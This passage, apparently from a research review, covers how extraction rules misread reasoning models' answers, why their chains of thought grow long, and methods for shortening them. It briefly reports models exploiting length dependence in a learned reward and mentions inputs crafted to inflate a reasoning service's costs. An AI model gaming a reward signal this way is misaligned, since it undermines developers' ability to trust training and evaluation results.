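If the pattern occurs several times, the program usually takes the last match, because conclusions tend to come at the end. It then tidies the answer, for example by removing a unit or a dollar sign, and compares it with the answer key. Even after finding the right text, the program may also mark it wrong because it treats "2.00" and "$2" as different answers.

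In this invented example, the question is which planet has the shortest day: (A) Mars, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn or (D) Neptune. The right answer is B. The trace reads, "Saturn turns once in under eleven hours, so the answer is C. Wait, Jupiter takes under ten. It must be Jupiter." The response reads, "Jupiter (B) has the shortest day, at just under ten hours. `\boxed{Jupiter}` Option C, Saturn, comes a close second."

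| Rule | Result | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| Letter after the last "the answer is", in the whole output | C | wrong |
| Letter after the last "the answer is", in the response only | nothing | wrong |
| Contents of the last box | Jupiter | wrong, because the key is "B" |
| Last option letter in brackets | B | right |
| Last capital letter from A to D standing alone | C | wrong |

Any reader can see that the model chose Jupiter, but four of the five rules mark it wrong. The other rule worked only by luck, because it would have returned C if the response had ended with "Saturn (C) comes a close second". The last rule has a further problem in English, because "A" is also a word.

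### Scores that depend on the rule

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, compared five rules on five open reasoning models. Three were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the other two were 8-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and general knowledge. These were the rules:

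- Strict-match looks for exact phrases such as "The answer is".
- Flexible-extract looks for an option letter in brackets near the end.
- Instructed-format adds a request to the prompt for the letter in a set "answer" field, and looks for it there.
- Answer-is-correct accepts more phrases, such as "X is the correct answer".
- Last-extract takes the last capital letter standing alone.

If a rule found no answer, the output counted as wrong. The order of the Qwen3 models on MMLU depended on the rule:

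| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-match | 8B | 32B | 14B |
| Flexible-extract | 8B | 14B | 32B |
| Answer-is-correct | 14B | 32B | 8B |

Last-extract also put the 14B model first. With the best rule for each model, the 14B model scored 83.8% and the other two each scored 82.1%. When scores are this close, a rule can change the ranking by misreading slightly more of one model's answers than another's.

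Jo and colleagues found much larger differences on two other tests, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more options:

| Rule | Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | R1-Llama-8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-match | 15.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Flexible-extract | 47.2% | 33.3% | 69.2% |
| Instructed-format | 52.6% | 93.5% | 54.8% |
| Answer-is-correct | 68.4% | 89.6% | 63.1% |
| Last-extract | 66.8% | not used | not used |

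On GSM8K, the small R1-Llama model scores twice as high as Qwen3-32B with flexible-extract, but almost 39 points lower with instructed-format. Instructed-format changes the prompt, so some of its effect may come from the models producing different outputs. Across the other methods, Qwen3-32B's GSM8K score still ranges from 3.3% to 89.6%.

Most researchers would doubt that Qwen3-32B gets only 3.3% of grade-school problems right, so they would probably look for a fault in the rule used to extract the answers. Smaller errors are easier to miss. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 72.1% under the rule in the testing software that Jo and colleagues used and 63.0% under the rules of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and both scores are plausible.

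Artificial Analysis had published a score of 79.8% for this model. For R1-Qwen3-8B, the other distilled model, the published score was 73.9% and the reproduced one 40.7%. Jo and colleagues suggest that undisclosed extraction rules may explain why researchers often can't reproduce published scores. But they used Artificial Analysis's own extraction rules here, so these gaps probably have other causes. They suspect that more specific prompts raised the published scores. Their limit of 4,096 tokens may also have lowered the reproduced ones.

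In a larger study, *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) separated failures to find an answer from failures to match it with the answer key. They asked 36 open models to end with "Final answer:" and scored the outputs with a rule that searched for those words. They compared these scores with labels from another language model, which agreed with human labels 97.5% of the time.

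On multiple-choice questions, the rule lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and its rank by almost 18 places. Of those points, 23.3 came from answers that the program found but failed to match with the key, and 0.5 came from outputs in which it found no answer. On mathematics, by contrast, Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points, 29.0 of them from outputs in which the program found no answer.

Newer commercial models are affected too. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, tested models on problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Many questions required a list of answers, which the scoring program compared with the key line by line, so one missing or shifted line could spoil everything after it. They then wrote a better parser, a program that extracts the answers, to deal with item labels and lists in an unexpected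 format. The score combines exact and partial matches:

| Model | Original score | With better parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |

Gemini overtook GPT-5.6 Sol without any change to its answers. There were only 14 tasks, and the program scored 13 of them, so a few formatting errors could change a score a lot.

The same contest suggests that long reasoning can make misreading worse. Teams also entered small models that had to finish within 30 minutes on one graphics card. Thirty-three teams tried step-by-step reasoning, but it lowered their scores on average, and none of the top six kept it. Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the time the reasoning took and to the extra text, which made the answers harder to extract.

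### Recurring faults

One common fault is that the model gives the text of an option instead of its letter. Jo and colleagues show models answering "Merton" or "fornix" where the answer key has a letter. A grading program could recognize these answers by also comparing them with the text of each option.

An extraction rule can also pick up an answer that the model considered and abandoned. In one example, the answer-is-correct rule took its answer from Qwen3-32B's trace because the response stated the final answer clearly but used typesetting commands that the rule didn't recognize. Taking the last match doesn't help if the model's final answer doesn't match the pattern.

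*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) searches only the response for the answer, which rules out picking up an answer from the reasoning trace. But a model can also revise its answer within the response. *LogicSkills* (2026) describes a check of 100 answers extracted by a language model. In the one clear error, the tested model revised part of its answer midway and the extractor missed the change.

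Answers to questions that ask for the incorrect option can be misread because many extraction rules search for the word "correct". Suppose the question is which of four numbers is not prime, and option A is 2. The model may write "A is correct, since 2 is prime" while it works through the options. A rule that matches "X is correct" could then return A, which is the wrong answer.

A trace may also be cut off before it reaches an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Jo and colleagues found that between 2.8% (Qwen3-32B) and 6.8% (R1-Qwen3-8B) of traces on MMLU were unfinished, mainly because the models had started repeating themselves. They applied each model's best rule to these outputs:

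| Model | Best rule | Right | Wrong | No answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Answer-is-correct | 37.1% | 32.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer-is-correct | 33.8% | 22.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Last-extract | 42.1% | 53.6% | 4.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | Flexible-extract | 26.6% | 65.7% | 7.8% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | Answer-is-correct | 25.5% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

Rules that look only for letters nearly always found one, but it was usually wrong. R1-Llama-8B's 26.6% accuracy is about what random guessing would achieve with four options. The program may be returning a letter that the model mentioned but did not choose as its answer. These failures have little effect on Qwen3-32B's overall score, because less than 1% of its outputs are unfinished and have no answer found.

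Cut-off outputs can also distort comparisons between models. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports that a program found no answer in 12.4% of a small model's MMLU outputs and 5.4% of a larger model's, mostly because the outputs were cut off. This made the small model look weaker than it was.

Researchers can avoid searching the text by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each option letter as its next token. But this only works if the model is about to state its choice. Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% when Verma had it write out answers to 1,000 MMLU questions. Comparing the letters' probabilities at the start of its reply instead gave a score of 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. The gap between the two methods was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

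### Safer ways to read an output

Most careful studies try the most reliable pattern first and use looser ones only if it fails. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked first for a boxed answer, then for an answer cue, and otherwise took the last number. They also checked some models' results by hand.

Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026), in *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, describe a fuller procedure for three small models answering mathematics questions:

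1. Look for the final-answer marker that the prompt asked for, and take the text after it.
2. If there is no marker, look for boxes, numbers, symbolic expressions and concluding phrases.
3. Remove differences of format, such as units, spacing and typesetting commands.
4. Compare the result with the key by a method suited to the type of answer, with a small tolerance for numbers.

They then sort each output into one of four groups: correct, wrong answer, extraction failure (there is text but no usable answer) and hard failure (a crash, a timeout or no output). Only correct outputs earn credit, but counting the other groups separately shows why a model lost marks.

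Studies differ on what to do with outputs that a program can't read. *PetriBench* (2026) counts them as incorrect, while *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* excludes them. If a model gets 80 answers right and 10 wrong, and 10 more are unreadable, its accuracy is 80% by the first method and 89% by the second. Readers can work out both figures if the study reports the number of unreadable outputs.

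Guessing is harder to defend because, with four options, a random pick is marked correct a quarter of the time even though the model didn't give that answer. According to *ABCD* (2026), the standard MMLU-Pro code can fall back on any stray option letter. *ABCD* searches for the full text of an option, then takes the last sentence, and picks an option at random if neither step gives an answer.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models judge pairs of responses on five criteria, choosing A, B or a tie for each. Their parser allows small departures from the requested format, such as "Response A" instead of "A". But if a verdict is missing, ambiguous or in conflict with another, the parser marks it as invalid and doesn't infer one from the judge's explanation. Invalid verdicts count as errors.

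| Judge | Outputs in exactly the requested format | Verdicts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9% | 95.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 31.6% | 62.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 76.9% | 90.5% |

These figures come from the condition where a judge gave all five verdicts in one output. One badly formatted line invalidates the whole output in the first column but may lose only one verdict in the second, so part of the gap comes from how the two columns are counted. The parser probably discards some verdicts that a person could work out, but this is safer than inventing verdicts.

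A lenient reading can still help show why a model failed. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) keeps its strict score as the official one and uses a looser parser only for diagnosis. Phi-4-Reasoning did very badly on some mathematics questions, largely because it wrote long, trace-like text that didn't end with an answer in the required format.

Before marking the answers, Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, recorded whether each output had been cut off and whether it contained an answer. On 150 mathematics questions with a limit of 2,048 tokens, three Qwen models averaged 82.9% and two DeepSeek models 75.0% when marked by fixed rules. Three language models then rechecked answers that the rules might have wrongly rejected. When all three judges had to agree before an answer counted as right, DeepSeek led by 6.9 points.

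Yang and Hou warn that they rechecked 93% of DeepSeek's rejected outputs but only 31% of Qwen's. This gap probably doesn't explain the reversal, because 49 of the 53 Qwen outputs they didn't recheck had been cut off without an answer. Even if the other four were all correct, Qwen's score would rise by less than one point. However, the judges might make the same mistakes as each other, and nobody rechecked the answers the rules had accepted.

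### What better reading cannot repair

Better reading won't help when an output contains no answer, as with the 49 Qwen outputs that were cut off and the empty answers that Sánchez and colleagues couldn't repair. A higher token limit might help, but the model would have to run again.

Often the model is simply wrong. In the tests by Powers and colleagues, Phi-3 was marked wrong on 97.4% of the eighth-grade mathematics questions, and the program failed to find an answer in only one output (0.16%). This doesn't quite rule out misreading, because looser fallback patterns will nearly always return something from a page of mathematics, even if it isn't the model's answer. The other two models scored 67.5% and 78.3% with the same program, so a general fault in it is unlikely. But Powers and colleagues didn't read Phi-3's outputs, and they warn that their prompt may not have suited the model. Someone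 would need to read a sample of the outputs to settle the question.

Changing the answer format can also make misreading look more common than it was. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, originally scored free-text answers to some questions by exact match. Replacing most of these questions with multiple-choice ones cut apparent reasoning failures from 168 to 77. Some models had probably known the answer but worded it differently. But choosing from a list is also easier than writing an answer, and on some of the new questions a guess would be right up to 25% of the time.

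Better reading also can't help if the model really changed its answer, as it did from 95 to 135 in the invented train example. Jo and colleagues propose replacing handmade rules with answer regeneration, another model call that outputs only the final answer. If that call is faithful to the response in the train example, it will still return 135.

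## Why the reasoning grows long

Researchers have proposed several causes of long reasoning, and most of them could be at work at the same time. Some come from training, which may favour length by accident or teach the model to copy long examples. Others come from how the model responds to a particular question.

Hard questions tend to produce long traces, wrong first guesses and repeated checking all at once, so correlations alone can't separate the causes. Researchers have changed some of the suspected causes and measured the length again, but not others:

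| Proposed cause | Has anyone changed it and measured the length? |
|---|---|
| A reward that ignores length | Only indirectly, through other rewards and different training questions |
| A training formula that divides by length | Yes, in several open models |
| Long training examples | Yes, in one model |
| A first guess that conflicts with the reasoning | Yes, in one model; in others there is only a correlation |
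| Repeated self-doubt | Only with a prompt that also asked for short answers |
| Internal directions that control reflection | Yes, though this doesn't explain where they come from |
| Missing premises | Partly, by comparing different sets of questions |

### A reward that ignores length

An outcome reward is the same for a right answer after 200 tokens as for one after 20,000. Zhai and colleagues argue that this is enough to make overthinking optimal. In their mathematical model, a question of difficulty K takes K successful moves to solve, and the reasoning model chooses one of three actions at each step:

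- Advance: attempt a move, which succeeds with probability p.
- Idle: write something that makes no progress, such as a restatement or a check.
- Stop: end the trace and answer.

The reward is 1 if the model has at least K successes when it stops, and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Zhai and colleagues present a theorem that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal. They reason that another attempt can only raise the chance of reaching K successes, so a policy that stops must do worse than one that keeps trying.

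A policy that attempts moves until it has K successes and then stops seems to disprove this. It earns the reward with probability 1, so it is optimal. Its expected length is also finite, because it needs K/p attempts on average, plus the step on which it stops. If K is 3 and p is 0.5, it makes six attempts on average before stopping.

The proof in the paper's appendix fails for this policy. Zhai and colleagues take any policy with a finite expected length and treat its M attempts like coin tosses, with M fixed in advance. All M attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^M, which is always above zero, so they conclude that the policy must sometimes lose. But when the simple policy stops depends on the results of its attempts. If it stops after three attempts, the formula gives a 12.5% chance that all three failed, when in fact all three must have succeeded.

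Zhai and colleagues can't rule this policy out, because their model lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. Their proof relies on a policy that counts its successes and keeps going whenever it has fewer than K. That policy adds at most K/p attempts on average, so it also wins with certainty in finite expected time.

The theorem would hold for a model that can't tell which of its attempts have succeeded. Such a model has to choose the number of attempts blindly. With K = 3 and p = 0.5, its chances are:

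| Attempts | Chance of at least 3 successes | Gain from one more attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.6% | 11.7 points |
| 10 | 94.5% | 2.2 points |
| 15 | 99.6% | 0.16 points |
| 20 | 99.98% | 0.009 points |

Each additional attempt raises the chance of success, so no finite number of attempts is best. But after 20 attempts the gain is probably too small to detect in training. The model could be certain of success only if it never stopped, and then it would never answer. Idling never helps, so even this version gives no reason to restate an answer.

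Real models are probably somewhere between these two cases. In their survey, Hu and colleagues report that a model's internal states carry information about whether its answer is right, but that the model doesn't use this information reliably. Zhai and colleagues also count all checking as idle, so their analysis leaves out the mistakes that checking corrects.

The part of the theorem that still holds is that an outcome reward does not depend on length. The simple policy would earn the same reward if it idled for 1,000 steps before stopping. Training with such a reward therefore neither discourages nor encourages surplus reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that it also doesn't ensure that the written reasoning matters to the answer.

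Zhai and colleagues tested four models that differed in size and training. All four wrote redundant traces, which they take as support for their theorem. But they also say that all four models learned from outcome rewards, either directly or by imitating a model that had. The comparison included no model trained in some other way, so it can't show that outcome rewards caused the redundancy.

If the reward doesn't depend on length, then the length of a model's responses should depend on which kinds of trace earn the reward. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with this. They used the same method to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, on two collections of questions. Its responses became much shorter on a mixed set of science, chart and social science questions, but grew longer when they added mathematics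 problems that needed more complex reasoning.

Hu and colleagues also describe training runs in which outputs first shrink and then lengthen. The model seems to learn basic skills first and later learn to link them into longer plans, which would make some of the added length useful.

Length also responds quickly when a reward does depend on it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a learned reward, which is a score from another model, that fell as responses got longer. Among correct responses, the average score dropped from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for the longest that finished within the token limit. The researchers corrected for this to four degrees and trained a model with each version of the reward. From the weakest correction to the strongest, response length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The paper attributes both the shortening and the lengthening to the models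 exploiting whatever dependence on length remained. This is good evidence that small features of a reward can set the length, but a learned score is a different kind of signal from a plain mark for right or wrong.

### A formula that goes easy on long mistakes

Even if the reward ignores length, the training method may not. DeepSeek-R1's training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

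1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question.
2. Each response i gets a reward Rᵢ, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program works out each response's advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. Training makes each token in the response more or less likely, with a weight of Aᵢ/Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is the number of tokens in the response.

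Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that the division by Lᵢ creates a length bias. Here is an invented group of four responses, two right and two wrong, so that the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5:

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 200 | +1 | +0.005 |
| Right, long | 10,000 | +1 | +0.0001 |
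| Wrong, short | 200 | −1 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, long | 10,000 | −1 | −0.0001 |

The penalty per token is 50 times as large for the short mistake as for the long one. Training therefore discourages short mistakes more than long ones, and wrong responses tend to get longer. For right responses, dividing by length favours short ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues expect the average length to rise when the model is mostly wrong and fall when it is mostly right.

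Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, an older training method whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where dividing by length does no harm because every text is packed to the same length.

To test their explanation, they removed the division by length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With the new version, called Dr. GRPO, wrong responses stopped growing steadily longer during training, and the model reasoned about as well as before. Removing both divisions together doesn't completely isolate the effect of length, but the standard deviation is the same for every response in a group, so it can't favour a long response over a short one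 to the same question.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports another intervention, in which a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right ones, as the bias would predict. But the effect can be small. In a GRPO run described in *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens after the first 100 training steps, while right answers stayed at 212. These figures come from only 100 grade-school problems, and the model got only some of those wrong.

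Some later recipes removed the division by length. DAPO, another variant from 2025, gives every token the same weight, whichever response it belongs to. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes DAPO and Dr. GRPO as only partial solutions to length bias. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), also from 2025, still divides by length.

The bias doesn't always make reasoning longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately with GRPO and GSPO under the same conditions, and its responses grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. They attribute the difference to a safeguard in GSPO that excludes a whole response from the update if the model's probability of writing it has changed too much. In practice the safeguard excludes more wrong responses than right ones, so the push towards short right answers is stronger than the push towards long wrong ones.

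They then multiplied each response's contribution by its length, which cancelled the division. The average response from Qwen2.5-7B grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens, and the average from Qwen3-30B-A3B grew from 6,757 to 11,014. Both models also became more accurate. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 59.2% to 76.3%.

The length bias is real, but it can't be the main reason that reasoning is long, because when researchers removed it, these two models wrote about one and a half times as much. It better explains why wrong answers in particular grow long under GRPO.

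### Habits copied from long examples

Models also learn to write long traces by imitation. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student trained on long traces learns to write long traces, whatever caused the teacher to write them. Zhai and colleagues extend their theorem to students, arguing that a student inherits the teacher's lack of any reason to stop, but imitation explains the length without the theorem.

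Their results contain some evidence of copying. They ranked seven areas of mathematics, such as geometry and number theory, by how redundant each model's traces were. The rankings for DeepSeek-R1 and its student R1-Distill-7B had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. But with only seven areas and several pairs of models to compare, one high correlation could be partly luck.

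Changing the training examples gives stronger evidence that models copy the length of their reasoning from them. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on short solutions to letter-counting questions. Its traces on such questions became about half as long, and its accuracy rose from 73.4% to 78.9%. When they applied the method to AIME 2024, traces shrank by about a fifth, but accuracy fell from 63.3% to 50.0%, which suggests that some of the copied length was useful.

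Some of the habit of reflecting is older than reasoning training. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made its first R1 models. Before any reinforcement learning, it already used words such as "wait" and "aha", and in one response it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero, a later model, reflected more often, but its reflections didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a habit the base model already had, probably learned from human writing.

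Developers may also have good reason to keep long training examples. According to Hu and colleagues, training on traces with reflection makes a model's first attempt more accurate, even though reflection rarely changes an answer when the model is in use. They also cite evidence that trace length can depend more on how closely a problem resembles the training data than on how much work it requires.

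### A first guess that conflicts with the reasoning

Dang and colleagues propose that an internal bias can lengthen the reasoning. This bias is a rough guess at the answer that the model forms when it reads the question. If the reasoning later reaches a different answer, the model keeps checking. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 has to count the letter r in "strawberry". Its immediate guess is 2, its careful count gives 3, and it then keeps rechecking the count.

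Dang and colleagues found each model's guess by making it answer without reasoning, 64 times per question. They measured how far these guesses were from the model's own final answer and split the questions in half by that distance. They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on letter counting, logic questions and AIME 2024. In every case, the model wrote 21% to 43% more on the half where its guesses were further from its final answer.

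To see whether difficulty explained this, Dang and colleagues measured how much the models wrote before their first answer. Within each task, that amount was nearly the same whether the guesses were close or far off, and most of the difference in length came after that answer. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, although a question could be easy to work through once and still be hard to answer with confidence.

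They also ran two experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In one, they deleted the question from the model's input as soon as it had written a first answer, and let it continue from its reasoning alone:

| Questions | Tokens before first answer | Total tokens, question kept | Total tokens, question deleted | Accuracy, kept | Accuracy, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 259 | 541 | 453 | 93.8% | 93.2% |
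| Letter counting, Chinese | 245 | 1,082 | 783 | 73.4% | 72.9% |
| Logic | 4,922 | 6,321 | 5,858 | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 5,023 | 10,796 | 7,706 | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 4,323 | 13,429 | 10,303 | 36.7% | 46.7% |

The reasoning after the first answer shrank by 31% to 54%, with little or no loss of accuracy. The seemingly large accuracy gains on AIME amount to one more correct answer out of 30 on the 2024 exam and three more on the 2025 exam. Some of these gains came from cases where the model had previously repeated the same text until it ran out of space.

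Deleting the question may also shorten the reasoning because the model can no longer reread it and start again. If that were the only reason, the traces should shrink by about the same proportion whether the first guess was close or far off. Instead, the gap between the two halves narrowed from 43.1% to 12.5% on AIME 2024 and from 31.5% to 15.2% on letter counting in Chinese, so part of the effect does seem to involve the guess.

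The other experiment changed the guess directly. Dang and colleagues chose 500 letter-counting questions on which the model's guesses were close to its final answers, and trained the model on false statements about those questions. For another 500, on which the guesses were far from the final answers, they trained it on true statements. Control runs used statements about other questions, in case the extra training itself affected the length of the reasoning.

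| Training statements | Tokens, control run | Tokens, after changing the guess |
|---|---|---|
| False, where guesses had been close | 356 | 455 |
| True, where guesses had been far off | 601 | 412 |

A false guess made the reasoning 28% longer, and a true one made it 31% shorter. This is the best evidence for any cause inside the model, but it comes from one medium-sized model counting letters. The true statements also taught the model the answers, which might have shortened its reasoning by making the questions easier.

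Dang and colleagues think the guess keeps its influence because looking back at the question revives the guess, but their evidence is a correlation. When the model wrote a word such as "wait", its attention to the question (a measure of how strongly the question's tokens affect the next one) was more than four times as high as at other points. The model may simply have been checking what it had to answer.

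### Repeated self-doubt

In *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the surplus to self-doubt, meaning repeated checks of information that is already correct. They had another language model label traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. More than 80% of the traces counted as overthinking on each of three sets of mathematics questions.

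Self-doubt appeared in 62% of traces on MATH-500, the hardest of the three datasets, but in only 13.5% on GSM8K-Zero and 5.9% on GSM8K. Most of the overthinking on easy questions must therefore have another cause. Self-doubt also describes the extra reasoning more than it explains it, since a trace full of repeated checks is long by definition, and why the model keeps checking is still unexplained.

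Peng and colleagues suggest that models defer too much to users and are reluctant to question what they are told. To test this, they told four models to check first whether the question contained all the necessary information, and to say so if it didn't. The models' outputs became about 37% shorter overall. But in the same prompt, they told the models to answer complete questions with the minimum number of tokens, which would shorten the outputs even if deference doesn't make them long. A fairer test would have left out the request for brevity. On GSM8K, however, the share of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces with self-doubt rose to 17.2% with this prompt.

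### Directions inside the model

Researchers can also change how much a model reflects by steering it, which means adding a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to its internal activity while it writes. Hu and colleagues review several studies that found separate directions for carrying out a step, reflecting on it, and switching to another approach. Steering a model towards carrying out steps reduced its excess reflection.

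Steering works best after the model has finished setting out the problem, and steering too strongly can make the model return to its original behaviour. Researchers have found directions for backtracking in base models, which fits the evidence that these habits exist before reasoning training.

Dang and colleagues tried a steering method called SEAL on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and measured its traces on letter-counting questions:

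| | Tokens, guess close to final answer | Tokens, guess far off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 935 | 1,229 | 31.5% |
| With SEAL | 581 | 805 | 38.5% |

Steering cut the length by more than a third and slightly improved accuracy, but the gap between the two groups didn't shrink. The method therefore seems to reduce reflection in general without removing the influence of the first guess. Steering also shows that something inside the model controls the length of its reasoning, but it doesn't explain why training made that reasoning so long.

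### Questions with something missing

Some of the longest traces come from questions that have no answer because a necessary fact is missing. Peng and colleagues measured average output length on ordinary mathematics questions and on sets of similar questions with a missing premise:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K type, premise missing | MATH-500 | MATH type, premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 591 | 1,552 | 3,095 | 6,106 |
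| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 551 | 1,249 | 3,058 | 6,414 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 555 | 973 | 2,847 | 6,286 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,681 | 2,957 | 3,970 | 6,081 |

Outputs were roughly one and a half to two and a half times as long when a premise was missing. The sets with and without missing premises contain different questions, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the extra length. Comparing each question with and without the missing premise would show whether they do.

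Hu and colleagues describe research in which models noticed early that a question was missing a premise, but then repeatedly doubted themselves and speculated about what the user meant. They also report that reinforcement learning makes models less willing to decline a question, even one that can't be answered.

A missing premise would also be a problem for the simple policy that disproves Zhai and colleagues' theorem. The policy is optimal for answerable questions, but it stops only after K successes, so it would never stop when no attempt can succeed. Their model excludes this case by assuming that p is above zero, but a real language model trained mostly on answerable questions could learn a similar rule and apply it to unanswerable ones.

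Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inducing Overthink* that people could use incomplete or inconsistent inputs to run up a reasoning service's costs.

Peng and colleagues' prompt gives better evidence here than it did for self-doubt, because it asked for brevity only on complete questions. On the GSM8K-type questions with a missing premise, the prompt cut Qwen3-32B's average output from 2,957 to 530 tokens and raised how often the model identified the problem from 43.0% to 81.9%. On the MATH-type questions, average output fell from 6,081 to 3,669 tokens, and the identification rate rose from 61.5% to 82.4%. The mention of brevity may still have had some effect, but much of the length probably came from the model trying to answer instead of saying that something was missing.

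## Whether models can be made to stop at the right time

Researchers have tried to shorten reasoning by training the model further to write less, or by adding a stopping rule without changing the model. A stopping rule is a test run during generation to determine when to end the reasoning. Both approaches can cut the length by about half with little loss of accuracy on easy questions. Results on hard questions are mixed, and there is little evidence that either approach keeps a model from abandoning a right answer.

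### Training on the model's own short answers

In their "2 plus 3" study, Chen and colleagues also tried to make QwQ-32B-Preview more concise. They built the training examples from its own outputs:

1. They sampled ten outputs for each question in a set of mathematics problems and discarded the wrong ones.
2. They shortened the rest. One version kept only the text up to the first right answer. Another also kept the next solution that reached the right answer, so that the model would still see an example of checking. A third kept later solutions only if they used a new method.
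3. They took the shortest result of each type as the good example and the longest original output as the bad one.
4. They trained the model to prefer the good example to the bad one.

They also tried using the shortest original output as the good example, without cutting anything from it. SimPO and DPO in this table are two methods of training on preferences:

| Good example | Training method | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens per output |
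|---|---|---|---|
| (original model) | none | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Shortest output | imitation, no bad example | 93.2% | 2,360 |
| Shortest output | DPO | 94.0% | 1,930 |
| Shortest output | SimPO | 92.4% | 1,872 |
| Up to first right answer | SimPO | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| First right answer and one check | SimPO | 92.8% | 1,331 |
| Only solutions with new methods | SimPO | 91.8% | 1,286 |

Training the model to imitate short outputs hardly changed the length, so the contrast with long ones seems to have been necessary. Chen and colleagues preferred the version with one check, which cut the output on MATH-500 by 44.7% and lost one right answer out of 500. (Their text gives the saving as 48.6%, but that figure matches their results for the easier ASDIV questions.) The version without the check lost ten right answers. The difference could partly be chance, but it fits the argument that some checking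 is worth the extra length.

The version with one check still shortened outputs substantially on harder questions. On GPQA, outputs became 35% shorter and accuracy went from 59.6% to 59.1%. On AIME 2024, they became 46% shorter and accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. The AIME difference is one question out of 30, which is too small to distinguish a slight loss from none.

### Charging for each token

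An outcome reward gives a model no reason to be brief, so Zhai and colleagues recommend adding a price for length. Training would then maximize

E[R] − λE[T],

where E means the average over many attempts, R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the length of the reasoning, and λ is the price. If λ is 0.0001 per token, 2,000 more tokens cost 0.2. They are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 20 points.

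If token use is penalized, even a model that can't tell which of its attempts have succeeded has a best place to stop. Take the earlier example, where a question needs three successful moves and each attempt at a move succeeds half the time. Suppose each attempt takes 500 tokens and so carries a penalty of 5 points. The ninth attempt raises the chance of a right answer by 5.5 points and the tenth by only 3.5, so the model should stop after nine, with a 91% chance of being right.

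The same penalty would be too large for harder questions. At 0.0001 per token, the penalty for 10,000 tokens cancels the reward for a right answer. According to Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B writes 18,342 tokens on average for an AIME 2025 question. A right answer of that length would score −0.83, while an immediate wrong guess would score about zero, so training would teach the model to give up. A penalty ten times smaller would avoid this, but 800 wasted tokens on an easy question would then lower the score by less than a hundredth of the reward for a right answer.

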